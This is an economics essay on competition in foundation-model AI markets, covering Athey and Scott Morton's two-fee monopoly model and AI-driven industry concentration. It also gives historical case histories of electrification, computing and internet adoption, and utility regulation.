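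The leak let outsiders adapt a finished model but did not give them the means to train the next one, and customers kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This fits Teece's framework, as does the market for synthetic insulin, which Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate more than two decades after their formulation patents expired. Some scholars, including Schrepel and Pentland, have proposed ways to classify how open a model is, to guide competition policy. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that openness alone brings competition, because a rival that knows exactly how a product works may still be unable to make and sell it.

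They list six assets that matter for foundation models: computing capacity, the systems that deliver a model to users, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and user feedback. An asset keeps entrants out only if they need it and cannot get it elsewhere. Public benchmarks are available to everyone, and anyone with money can rent computing capacity, though often from a company that sells its own models. Distribution looks harder to replace, since Google and Microsoft can build their models into web browsers that people already use. Safety procedures could become a barrier if governments set demanding rules that established developers already know how to meet.

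Money can evidently buy many of these assets. Korinek and Vipra note that Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three highest-ranked models within 17 months of its founding, though it also benefited from its close ties to the social network X. The need for complementary assets therefore better explains why small firms stay out than why one firm would win, and it points to an oligopoly of rich companies.

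Under such an oligopoly, Azoulay and colleagues expect new firms to build mostly applications, as they did on smartphones, where thousands of companies write apps and two control the operating systems. They think the best hope for a more open market is a "rogue" technology giant that gives its models away because it earns its money elsewhere. Their candidate was Meta, which was still publishing the parameters of a large model in October 2026. But free models also reduce what other firms can earn from building their own, so a rogue firm could help application companies while discouraging new model developers. Android had a similar effect, in that phone makers and app writers gained from it but few new operating systems appeared.

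### A monopolist with two fees

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) assume that a country imports AI from a foreign monopolist and work out the effects on the country's businesses and workers. They do not try to explain how the monopoly would arise. The monopolist can charge an access fee for using AI at all and a usage fee for each unit. The economy has two sectors, one that can adopt AI and one that employs the workers AI displaces.

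In the sector that can adopt AI, many firms sell slightly different products. The number σ measures how readily customers switch between them, and each firm sets its price so that a share 1/σ of its revenue is left after running costs. From this it must pay a domestic licence fee F and the access fee φ. New firms enter as long as they can cover both. If customers spend E on the whole sector, each of its N firms takes in E/N, so entry stops when E/(σN) = F + φ, or

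N = E/(σ(F + φ)).

With E = 1000, σ = 5 and F = 10, there is room for 20 firms if the supplier charges no access fee. An access fee of 10 cuts that to 10 firms. Either way, the firms together have 200 left after running costs. Without the access fee, all of this goes to licence fees, which the government returns to households. With it, 100 goes abroad. Customers also lose half the range of products, which in this model is as bad for them as a 19% increase in every price.

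The calculation holds E fixed. In the full model, payments abroad reduce national income and therefore spending, which further reduces the number of firms. The usage fee does not appear in the formula because firms pass it on to customers. It raises product prices and affects entry only through income.

The supplier cannot charge whatever it likes, since a firm can refuse AI, keep its old production method and save the access fee. Athey and Scott Morton call the highest pairs of fees that firms will accept the adoption frontier. Suppose that the old method costs 100 per unit of output, that the AI method needs 40 of skilled labour plus the usage fee, and that AI costs the supplier nothing to run. If spending and wages stay fixed, the model's equations give these results:

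| Case | Usage fee | Access fee | Firms | Price of a product | Price index, allowing for variety | Supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage fee only | 60 | 0 | 20 | 125 | 100 | 480 |
| Both fees, no caps | 44 | 10 | 10 | 105 | 100 | 520 |
| Usage fee capped at 30 | 30 | 32 | about 5 | 88 | 100 | 495 |
| Both fees capped | 30 | 10 | 10 | 88 | 83 | 443 |

The second row is very close to the most profitable choice. When a regulator caps the usage fee at 30, each product becomes about a sixth cheaper. But the cap also makes AI more attractive to firms, so the supplier can triple the access fee without driving them to the old method. Half the firms leave the market, and the loss of variety cancels out the benefit of lower prices. Customers gain only if the regulator caps both fees. The cancellation is exact in this simplified version because the supplier always captures AI's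 whole advantage over the old method. Athey and Scott Morton claim only that regulating one fee does not guarantee that the country gains.

Much of this depends on the supplier having no competitor. A rival with a similar model could undercut either fee, and Athey and Scott Morton expect open-weight models to limit what a supplier can charge. The results also depend on the assumption that AI is imported, which suits most countries better than the United States, where much of the fees would go to domestic companies and count as national income. Athey and Scott Morton think the model is still a useful approximation if those profits reach only a few people. Their model also leaves out investment in better AI, which they acknowledge might fall if the supplier's profits were cut too far.

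AI companies might not charge their users in either of these ways. The economist Catherine Tucker, the paper's discussant, talks about subscriptions and advertising in the Technology Policy Institute's *Monetizing AI*. A supplier funded entirely by advertising would charge users neither fee, so a cap on fees would not affect it. Athey and Scott Morton limit their analysis to AI sold to businesses, where charging for use is more common.

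### Double harm to displaced workers

In many economic models, workers replaced by a machine benefit when its price rises, because some employers hire them back. Athey and Scott Morton describe conditions under which the higher price instead harms these workers, adding to what they lost when they were replaced.

Unskilled workers first lose when firms adopt AI. In the main model, adopters stop employing them altogether. They crowd into the other sector, where each extra worker adds less output than the last, so their wages fall. They lose again if the supplier later raises its fees while staying within the adoption frontier. AI is still cheaper than the old method for every firm, so no firm rehires the displaced workers, who now also pay more for products made with AI.

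Suppose a worker earns 100 and spends half of it on these products. AI lowers the wage to 85 and the products' prices by 20%, so the worker can buy about 95% of what they could before. If higher fees then push prices back up to 5% below their original level, the worker can buy only about 87%. Competition among suppliers can prevent this further loss, but the initial 5% loss can occur even when AI is sold at cost.

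The result depends on how the other sector uses labour. If it needs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, higher fees may raise unskilled wages, because the fees drive skilled workers into that sector too. If fees rise beyond the frontier, firms stop using AI and the old jobs return.

Lehr and Restrepo (2025) find that an AI company concerned with labour-market stability should, in the short run, charge more than the profit-maximising price, especially if its product may displace low-paid workers. A company that valued profit and general welfare should instead price closer to cost. The advice on stability seems to contradict double harm, but it makes sense if a high price slows adoption and so saves jobs for a time. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, the jobs have already gone, and a somewhat higher price does not bring them back. Which analysis applies to an industry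 depends on whether its firms are still deciding whether to adopt AI or have already reorganised around it.

### Concentration among the firms that use AI

Even with many AI suppliers, AI could concentrate the industries that buy it. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) study this in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a draft working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. In their model, firms differ in productivity and must pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, such as the cost of retraining staff and reorganising production. Large firms can spread this cost over more sales, so they adopt first.

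For example, if the largest firm in an industry makes 30% of sales and AI raises an adopter's output by half, the firm's share rises to 39% when it alone adopts. Its share falls back to 30% once every firm adopts. In the full model, cheaper AI helps existing users grow and brings in smaller adopters. The growth of existing users matters more at first, and new adoption matters more later. Concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI, whether adoption rises because AI gets better or because the fixed cost falls.

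A US Census survey found that about 18% of businesses were using AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and Firooz and colleagues infer that concentration should now fall as AI spreads. But although they fitted their model to that survey, only 15.2% of firms use AI in the fitted version, which puts the economy almost exactly at the point where concentration peaks. A modest error in the fixed cost or in the spread of firm sizes could put it on either side. They also mention a survey of senior executives in which around 70% of firms used AI, so where the economy sits relative to the peak also depends on what counts as use.

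They compare the model with data on listed US companies, using job advertisements for AI skills as a sign of adoption. From 2010 to 2018, industries where these advertisements grew faster became more concentrated. Advertisement growth one standard deviation higher was associated with an extra rise of about 8 percentage points in the top firm's share of sales. From 2019 to 2025, the link was close to zero. This pattern is consistent with a peak, but the later period also includes the pandemic and a change in the kind of AI that firms were buying, and the regressions cover fewer than 90 industries.

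In the model, the average markup keeps rising after concentration starts to fall, because improvements in AI lower adopters' costs and adopters keep part of the saving. In the data, the link between AI and markups also stayed positive in both periods. An authority that watched only market shares could therefore conclude that competition was improving while customers paid a growing margin over cost.

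Firooz and colleagues assume that new AI suppliers can enter freely if they pay a fixed cost, whereas Athey and Scott Morton assume a monopolist. Neither paper explains why its assumption should hold for foundation models, so a regulator would need evidence on entry and prices to know which kind of market it faces. The choice of assumption matters even for the rise and fall of concentration. A monopolist's access fee would add to the fixed cost of adopting AI, and a large enough fee could keep small firms from adopting it and leave the benefits with large firms.

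In the model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, policies that increase price competition between application firms can unexpectedly raise those firms' profits at the provider's expense. Policies that increase quality competition raise the provider's profit and reduce the application firms' profits, so these firms may oppose the only approach that always helps consumers. Whether price competition or computing subsidies help consumers more can change as computing gets cheaper. To know when to switch, a government would need figures on computing costs from the provider and on data preparation from the application firms.

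## Case histories of how electricity, computers and the internet spread

Firooz and colleagues treat the cost of adopting a new technology as a fixed sum. When American factories switched from steam to electricity, much of that cost went into rebuilding the factory, and nearly all of the gain came from the rebuilding.

In 1899, electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity that drove factory machinery, and about 3% of American homes had electric light. Both shares took about two more decades to reach half. The economic historian Paul David described this slow start in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, to explain why computers were doing so little for productivity. Many writers now apply the comparison to AI, as Pethokoukis (2023) does in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*.

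### From line shafts to separate motors

A steam-powered factory of the 1880s usually had one central engine. It turned iron or steel "line shafts", about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these to shorter shafts and on to the machines, which had to stand in parallel rows. The shafts and belts turned from morning until night, however few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used the engineering journals of the time to trace how electric motors replaced this system in three stages, which overlapped by decades.

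At first, manufacturers put a motor where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. One motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The mill gained cheap power from a dam upriver, but nothing on the factory floor changed. A shoe factory in Maine still used this arrangement in 1962.

Under group drive, which spread from the 1890s, each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in total. A manager could switch off an idle department. Shafts could also point in any direction, so one wheel maker built a factory with six wings. Coal use typically fell by 20–25%.

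Unit drive gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. It usually cost more to install than group drive because it needed more total motor capacity, often five to seven times as much. A motor that drives a group can be sized for the group's average load, since the machines seldom all reach peak load at once, but a separate motor must be sized for its own machine's peak.

Savings on power could not justify much of this expense. Energy made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so cutting coal use by a quarter lowered the total by less than 1%. But in 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric driving often raised output by 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. A 25% rise cuts the cost per unit, excluding materials, by a fifth. The head of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times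 as much power.

The extra output had several sources:

- Manufacturers could place machines in the order of the work, so that materials travelled less.
- With no shafts overhead, cranes could reach any part of the floor. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without enlarging its building.
- Belts had slipped under load, and changing a machine's speed often meant stopping to move one. A motor kept a steadier speed, and the operator could adjust it at the machine.
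- A growing firm could add a department without rehanging shafts or stopping production.

Crocker's figures probably overstate electricity's benefits, because they came from manufacturers who had already chosen it and were describing it to fellow engineers, and there was no comparison group. But the national statistics for the 1920s support the same conclusion.

### Why it took so long

Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, yet unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became the usual method only after the First World War. David attributed much of the delay to old factories that were still usable. Suppose that a steam-powered plant costs 100 a year to run and an electric one 85, and that building either kind costs the equivalent of 20 a year. A firm that needs a new plant chooses electricity, because the total is 105 a year rather than 120. A firm that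 already has a steam plant keeps it, because running it costs 100 a year and switching would cost 105. Electrification therefore had to wait until old plants wore out or demand justified new ones.

The machines also had to change, because toolmakers had designed them for belts. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products to unit drive. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend.

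Cheap purchased electricity also came late. In 1909 manufacturers generated their own power for 64% of their motor capacity. By 1919 they bought the power for 57% of it, after steam turbines and larger networks had lowered the cost of central generation and state-regulated utilities had cut their rates. Purchased power mattered most to small manufacturers, many of whom could not afford a generating plant and had rented shaft power along with floor space in somebody else's building.

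Know-how was also scarce. David stressed that it took time to build up a body of architects and engineers who had worked out how to electrify many kinds of factory. Power companies supplied some of this expertise. In 1905 Detroit Edison announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free. It was in effect paying for part of its customers' co-invention, and it could expect to recover the money through electricity sales.

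### Other causes of the 1920s surge

Between 1919 and 1929, American manufacturers raised output by 64% while using 5% fewer hours of labour and only 8% more capital, according to figures that Devine reproduces. Total factor productivity measures output relative to labour and capital combined. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that it grew in manufacturing by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

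They give electricity much of the credit for two reasons. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a shared cause rather than a run of unrelated inventions. Industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital, and this link strengthened during the decade.

But they argue that technology alone cannot explain the surge. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, which had averaged over a million people a year before 1914. Relative to other prices, industrial wages in the 1920s were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to save labour and keep experienced staff. Investment was high, so firms built many new factories. A growing number of workers had been to high school and could learn new routines quickly. Ford had publicised the details of its assembly line, and other firms copied them.

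Changes in management are a rival explanation. In an earlier report, Devine discusses the historian Alfred Chandler's argument that large companies run by salaried managers matured at about the same time and coordinated production better than markets had. Ford took five years to cut the time between mining ore and finishing a car from 14 days to 3.4, partly by buying its suppliers. Electric motors made some of this easier, but they do not explain why Ford bought mines and railways.

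British factories electrified later than American ones but faster, because they could copy methods that Americans had spent decades working out, and they had roughly caught up by the end of the 1930s. On comparable figures, annual growth in manufacturing productivity rose from 0.7% before 1910 to 5.3% in the 1920s in the United States, but only from 0.6% before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937 in Britain. Output per unit of capital rose in every British manufacturing group, so electricity had similar kinds of effects in both countries. David and Wright point to differences in schooling, management and labour relations to explain Britain's smaller gain. Britain also lost export markets and had an overvalued currency in the 1920s, and a comparison of two countries cannot show how much each of these factors mattered. It does make it hard to believe that the same amount of electrification always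 brings the same rise in productivity.

### The productivity paradox and the J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David answered that it was too early to expect to see it there. Computers provided about 0.5% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and 13.8% in 1990. David and Wright calculate that by the late 1980s computers had spread about as far as factory electrification had at the start of the twentieth century.

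They add that the personal computer's generality slowed its effect on productivity, since nobody had fitted it to a particular job. In the 1970s, firms bought machines built for single tasks, such as word processing. General-purpose computers displaced these in the 1980s because they were more flexible, but office workers mostly used them to make better-looking documents and more reports, and the organisation of the work stayed the same. Many companies also kept their mainframes and used personal computers as terminals for them, much as earlier manufacturers had added electric motors to buildings full of shafts.

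*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) offers an explanation based on measurement. Co-invention produces things of lasting value, such as better processes and trained staff, but most never appear in the accounts as assets.

Suppose a factory's 100 workers make 100 units a year, and for five years the owner has ten of them reorganise the factory instead. Output falls to 90. The statistics record the same 100 workers and no new asset, so productivity appears to fall by 10%. Then all 100 return to making goods, and the better organisation yields extra output every year. At an interest rate of 10%, the project breaks even if it adds about 6 units a year. Measured productivity then jumps from 90 to 106, an 18% rise, even though the investment has only broken even. Only output above 106 would be a true gain. On a graph, the fall and later rise look like a letter J.

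For a whole economy, true productivity growth exceeds measured growth by

(λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K).

Here zI/Y is measured investment in the technology as a share of output, and λ/z is the total value, measured and unmeasured, of what a firm builds per dollar of measured investment. The last bracket is the growth rate of investment minus that of the capital stock. If firms do a dollar of unrecorded reorganisation for every dollar they spend on computers, λ/z is 2. If computer investment is also 2% of output and grows by 30% a year while the stock grows by 10%, the statistics understate growth by 0.4 percentage points a year. Once investment grows more slowly than the stock, they overstate growth. When the two rates are equal, the error disappears, even if firms are still reorganising.

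In a revised version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that true US productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, mainly because of software. The widening gap means that official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period.

These estimates depend on the stock market. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare what investors think a company is worth with the assets on its books, and they treat much of the difference as unmeasured capital. Their model assumes that firms are competitive, so if a software company is worth more than its assets because it has market power, the method can count expected monopoly profits as the value of useful reorganisation. This is a serious problem for using the J-curve in arguments about competition, because high share prices could be evidence of either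 useful reorganisation or market power.

The J-curve also fits electrification less well than "The Productivity J-Curve" suggests. Before 1914 most manufacturers had not begun to reorganise, so there was little unmeasured investment. Slow adoption is enough to explain the slow productivity growth of those years. Mismeasurement could matter more for the 1920s, when some of the recorded surge may have been a return on earlier reorganisation.

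In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) find that US factories using industrial AI first lost productivity and gained later. They attribute the early loss to costly adjustment, "not just mismeasurement", since stocks of half-finished goods rose, for example. The later gains went to factories that got through the early losses, so a firm deciding whether to adopt should expect a smaller gain than the survivors' average.

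### Co-invention in computing and on the internet

The cost of this adjustment varies widely among firms. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, trace research on the subject to a 1996 study by Bresnahan and Greenstein. The study followed large companies as they moved to client/server systems, in which desktop machines share work with central computers. Each company's co-invention consisted of new software and procedures suited to its own business. Later research found that organisations with lower co-invention costs were more likely to adopt.

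Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein examined how 86,879 American business establishments used the commercial internet in 2000. They distinguished basic uses, which needed little expertise, from advanced ones, and uses within one establishment from those that connected it to others.

| | Mainly within one site | Between sites |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Internal web pages: no consistent difference between town and country | Email and web browsing: more common in less populated areas |
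| Advanced | Software for planning operations or managing customer records: more common in big cities | Online transactions: no consistent difference |

Two forces explain the pattern. Advanced uses required skilled people, who were easier to find in cities. Communication with other sites was worth more to a business far from its customers and suppliers, which favoured remote places. Where only one force was at work, its effect is clear. For online transactions, the two roughly cancelled out. The data come from one year, so they show where each use had spread by 2000 but not how long the gaps lasted.

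Among hospitals that bought electronic medical records, large ones and those in cities with many health-technology workers were more likely to cut their costs, though only after several years. Six years after adoption, hospitals without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs and little benefit, so their fall in performance had not been followed by the gains that a J-curve predicts.

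Similarly, Kenny and Yang find that poorer countries have caught up faster in technologies that people consume than in those that businesses use for production. They compare many different technologies, though, whereas the internet study compares uses of a single one. Industrial AI seems to follow the pattern so far. In 2021 only 22.8% of US manufacturing plants reported any use of it. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) link adoption to size, newer digital systems and structured management.

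Large firms thus get a head start from easier access to skilled people. In Firooz and colleagues' model, they can also spread the cost of adoption over larger sales. Purchased electricity, by contrast, helped small manufacturers by sparing them a large fixed cost. Renting a foundation model by the query spares a small firm the cost of training one, but the firm still has to reorganise its work.

### Reasoning from a few successes

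Economists study electricity and computers because these technologies turned out to matter. Suppose that twenty promising technologies have each had little effect on productivity after twenty years, and that three of them later transform the economy. A historian who studies only those three will find that every great technology started slowly, but anyone who predicts a transformation from a slow start will be wrong about seventeen of the twenty. The real proportion is unknown because nobody has compiled a list of the promising technologies that never transformed the economy.

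Adding more successes does not solve this problem, and it requires a looser definition of a general-purpose technology. Some scholars count lasers, railways and flexible manufacturing. David and Wright worry that with lists of this length "the concept may be getting out of hand", and they suggest that some entries are really parts of larger breakthroughs. A strict definition leaves very few cases, but loosening it adds cases that have less in common.

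Not every technology usually listed as general-purpose required as much reorganisation as electricity. When American factories switched from water power to steam, before electricity arrived, they kept their shafts and belts and changed little in their layout, as Devine notes. They chose steam for its cost and because it did not depend on a river or the season. Someone who used that switch to forecast the effects of electricity would have missed most of them.

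The delays also seem to have shortened, though this depends partly on the choice of dates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a half-century of stagnant wages during Britain's industrial revolution and a generation for electrification. The American productivity boom of the 1990s came about 25 years after Intel's first microprocessor, but over forty years after the first commercial computers of the early 1950s, a delay about as long as electricity's. The trend is therefore an unreliable basis for expecting an even shorter delay for AI. Britain's rapid electrification shows that the delay also depends on whether a country has to work out the methods itself.

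David and Wright think a historical analogy like theirs can show that it is too soon to be disappointed by a technology, but not that a surge in productivity must follow, or when. The path depends on decisions that firms and governments have not yet made.

Finally, past technologies had different benefits, and a new kind of benefit can bring a new kind of co-invention. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with software that predicts heart attacks in an emergency department. On their invented but plausible figures, doctors and administrators both want a cheap preliminary test for a patient with a 15% risk. If better software identifies a patient with a 50% risk, the doctors still want the cheap test, but the administrators want to go straight to the expensive procedure. Better predictions have created a dispute, and settling it may require new rules on billing and legal liability.

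## Case histories of how electricity, telephone and internet firms were regulated

In 1909 American factories still generated most of the electricity for their own motors. To win their business, the companies that sold power from central stations had to borrow heavily to build large plants and run wires through the streets. Some of the companies' leaders asked for public regulation, partly because they thought it would make borrowing cheaper.

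### Insull's case for a regulated monopoly

Customers who share a power station need less generating capacity than customers who each have their own, because they do not all want power at the same time. Suppose a factory needs 1,000 kilowatts by day and 100 at night, and a theatre district needs the reverse. Separately they need generators for 2,000 kilowatts, but together they need only 1,100. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's largest power company, built his business on this principle. According to the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market group, he extended his network to suburbs and farms partly because the suburbs used the most power in winter and the farms in summer.

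A factory with its own generator needed no wires in the street and could heat its building with the waste steam. Insull competed with these generators by charging large customers a fixed sum based on their peak demand plus a low price per unit, so that using more power cost them little.

In June 1898 Insull told the industry's trade association that competition frightened investors and made companies pay "a very high price for capital". *1898's Historic Speech*, in Public Utilities Fortnightly, reprints passages in which he argued that one company should have exclusive control of each territory and, in return, public bodies should set its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit. According to MasterResource, a free-market blog, he preferred state regulation to dealing with local politicians or city takeovers of power companies.

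Before states took over, city councils controlled the electricity industry by granting franchises, or permissions to use the streets, often to several rival firms. In 1907 Wisconsin and New York moved this control to state commissions. According to a history from the Cato Institute, Wisconsin's law, which other states copied, let its commission set prices, decide who could enter the market, and approve new capacity and new issues of shares and bonds. A city could still end a franchise, but only by buying the company's assets.

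### How a commission sets a price

Under rate-of-return regulation, a commission lets a utility collect enough revenue to cover its running costs and pay investors a set return on the money they have put into its plant. That money, less depreciation, is the rate base. Suppose a utility has a rate base of $100 million:

| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Fuel, wages and repairs | $15 million |
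| Depreciation | $4 million |
| Taxes | $2 million |
| Return of 7% on the rate base | $7 million |
| Revenue allowed | $28 million |

If the utility expects to sell 400 million kilowatt-hours, the price is 7 cents each. If investors felt safe enough to accept a 6% return, the price would fall to 6.75 cents, which is the saving Insull had in mind.

Companies and commissions argued most about the rate base. If the same plant would now cost $150 million to rebuild and the commission must use that figure, the price rises to almost 7.9 cents. An 1898 Supreme Court decision allowed utilities to demand a return on the "fair value" of their property. The two sides fought over what "fair value" meant until 1944, when the Court gave commissions more freedom.

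The price then stays fixed until the next hearing. If sales grow to 500 million kilowatt-hours while running costs rise by only $2 million, the utility takes in $35 million and has $12 million left for investors, a 12% return. At the next hearing, the commission can cut the price to 6 cents. The delay therefore gives a utility a reason to find customers and save money, and customers benefit later through lower prices.

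This worked well until about the late 1960s, while bigger plants and better turbines kept lowering the cost of power. When fuel prices and interest rates rose in the 1970s, the same delay left utilities with too little revenue. In 1981 Navarro, then a researcher at Harvard, warned that the failures of state commissions could lead to brown-outs and power cuts in the coming decades.

The method can also encourage waste. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a utility will use too much capital if its allowed return is higher than investors require. Suppose the commission allows 7%, investors require 6%, and a $10 million machine would save $0.9 million of fuel a year. With $0.4 million of depreciation and a $0.6 million return to investors, the machine would cost $1 million a year, so an unregulated firm would not buy it. A regulated utility would gain $0.1 million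 a year by buying it, and its customers would pay $0.2 million more. Economists have had trouble finding this effect in practice. McKay (1978) reviewed four attempts to test for it in American electricity and criticised all of them.

### Holding companies and the 1935 Act

By the early 1930s, eight groups controlled nearly three quarters of the private electricity industry through holding companies, which own shares in other companies. Suppose a utility with $100 million of assets raises a quarter of its money from voting shares and the rest from bonds and non-voting shares. Half of the voting shares, enough for control, cost $12.5 million. If a holding company raises that sum in the same way, an investor can control it with $1.6 million. Adding another holding company on top reduces the amount needed to about $200,000. Whoever owned the top company made large gains in good years, but a modest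 fall in the utility's profits could wipe out the companies above it. Samuel Insull's holding companies collapsed in 1932.

Holding companies also exposed a weakness in cost-based pricing. A holding company could sell engineering and management services to the utilities it owned. The utilities counted the fees as costs, and customers paid them. A state commission could question the fees but often could not examine the books of a parent company in another state.

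The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 made utility holding companies register with the federal securities regulator, limited most of them to a single connected system, and required them to provide services to their utilities at cost. It covered ownership and accounts that state commissions could not oversee, although price regulation was based on the assumption that they could. A companion law put wholesale sales of electricity across state lines under federal control. Congress repealed the holding company law in 2005.

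### Electricity for farms

In 1930 about 85% of non-farm homes had electricity, but fewer than 10% of farms did. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) quotes a company magazine's explanation from 1925 that a mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only about three in the country. In one trial, the industry's trade association supervised lines to 359 families and lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000. In another trial, at Red Wing, Minnesota, farms used 50% more electricity than planners had predicted. This suggests companies underestimated demand, although the Red Wing farmers got free use of appliances.

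The federal government set up the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to supply cheap power in one region, and the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in 1935 to lend money at low interest for lines and wiring. Another agency helped households borrow for appliances. The cost of building a mile of line roughly halved under the REA programme. By 1955 the programme had financed 1.4 million miles of line serving 4.8 million customers, and by 1960 nearly every farm had electricity. Private companies also extended their lines in this period, so the federal loans do not account for all of the growth in rural electrification.

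Lewis and Severnini measure the effects of electrification in 2,162 rural counties using each county's distance from a large power plant. Power companies chose their sites for water, fuel and access to cities, and rural customers used less than 10% of a typical plant's output, so new plants brought electricity closer to some farms more or less by accident. In counties that got closer to a plant, property values and farm employment rose, but local incomes did not change noticeably. Lewis and Severnini estimate that a typical farm would have given up 24% of its income for electricity, and that 60% of the benefit came from better living conditions at home.

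The 24% figure depends on a large extrapolation. Being ten miles closer to a plant raised the share of farms with electricity by about a third of a percentage point, and the value of farmland by just under half a percent. To estimate the value of connecting every farm, Lewis and Severnini scale this result up about 300 times and attribute the whole increase in land value to electricity on the farms. If new plants raised land values in any other way, for example by bringing better roads, the true figure is lower.

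They also find that counties with early access had 15% more people in 2000 than similar counties that got electricity later. Some of those people would presumably otherwise have lived in the later counties, so the figure does not measure the national gain. But the study supports the view that many farms without power would have benefited from it. By 1930, commissions had been regulating prices for more than twenty years without getting power to most of those farms. A duty to serve everyone in a territory does little for people outside it, and somebody has to pay for connections that lose money.

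### Wiring codes and product testing

Protection against electrical fires and shocks came mainly from safety standards rather than price commissions. Fire insurers had a direct interest in safe wiring and backed much of the early work on these standards. Underwriters' Laboratories began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, and the first National Electrical Code appeared in 1897. Cities and states gave the code legal force by adopting it, and local inspectors enforced it.

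These rules applied whether or not a firm had a monopoly. A factory with its own generator had no regulated price, but its wiring could still cause a fire. A lamp maker with dozens of competitors could get its products tested just as a large manufacturer could.

### Whether commissions lowered prices

In 1962 George Stigler and Claire Friedland tested whether state commissions kept electricity prices down, which economists had mostly taken for granted. They compared states in the early 1920s, when about a third still had no state regulation. After allowing for income, urbanisation, fuel prices and hydroelectric power, they found that prices in regulated and unregulated states differed by less than 5%. They concluded that regulation had little effect, perhaps because customers and investors could go elsewhere if prices were wrong.

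Stigler and Friedland's estimate of the effect of regulation was wrong. In an essay in Chicago Booth Review (1993), the economist Sam Peltzman reports that they had coded each regulated state as 10 instead of 1 and had used base-10 logarithms where natural logarithms were needed. The coding error made the effect look 10 times too small and the logarithm error a further 2.3 times, for a combined factor of about 23.

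Peltzman reran the calculation on the original data and found that regulation had lowered prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half. The corrected result was no stronger statistically, so the data are also compatible with a much smaller effect.

Jarrell (1978), in *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry*, found that the first states to regulate were those where power companies competed, and that prices and profits began to rise after regulation started. On this evidence, commissions protected the companies from competition. Economists use the term capture when an agency serves the industry it regulates.

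Jarrell's finding also undermines the corrected version of Stigler and Friedland's result. Suppose competition keeps the price at 6 cents in one state until regulation raises it to 7, while an unregulated monopolist in another state charges 9. Anyone who then compares the two states will find that the regulated price is 22% lower, even though regulation raised it by 17%.

Prices can rise after regulation even if companies have not captured the regulator. Competition between companies with high fixed costs can push prices too low to cover replacing their equipment, and such prices cannot last. Once a company has laid its wires, a city council can also hold prices down to little more than the cost of fuel and wages, because the company cannot move the wires elsewhere. Giberson's *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation* discusses the possibility that companies wanted state commissions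 to protect them from this treatment, rather than to secure monopoly profits.

If that were the main effect, investment should have risen under state commissions. Thomas Lyon and Nathan Wilson found in 2012 that it fell. Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation* treats this finding as support for capture, but investment would also fall if commissions stopped companies from building duplicate lines, as the public-interest account says they should.

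Stigler set out a general theory of capture in 1971, based on the idea that a few producers with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that his evidence did not rule out the public-interest explanation, and Stigler later accepted versions of the theory in which regulators also answer to other groups. Commissions may well have restrained prices where a company already had a monopoly and raised them where companies had been competing. Insull's support for regulation fits either account, since he expected it to bring cheaper capital and keep out rivals.

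### Data services on telephone lines

By the 1960s businesses were using telephone lines to reach distant computers. In 1966 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated interstate telephone service, opened an inquiry into whether it should regulate the computer services as well. Bernard Strassburg, the official behind the inquiry, later said in an interview quoted in History of Computer Communications that he had wanted a regulator to "be out in front" for once.

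The FCC held three Computer Inquiries, which Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission’s Computer Inquiries*, reviews:

- Computer I, which ended in the early 1970s, tried to separate computers that ran the telephone network from computers that processed customers' data. A telephone company that sold data processing had to do it through a separate business, which bought its lines at the same published prices as everyone else. Some services did both jobs and fitted neither category.
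- Computer II, in 1980, classified services instead of machines. Basic service only carried information from one place to another. Enhanced service did something more with it, such as storing messages or searching a database.
- Computer III, from 1986, kept those two categories but let the large telephone companies replace separate subsidiaries with accounting rules and duties to connect rivals on equal terms.

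Anyone could start an enhanced service without asking the FCC to approve the service or its prices, and the telephone company had to sell that service the lines it needed. Without this duty, freedom from regulation would have helped enhanced services much less, because the telephone company could have refused to carry its competitors' data.

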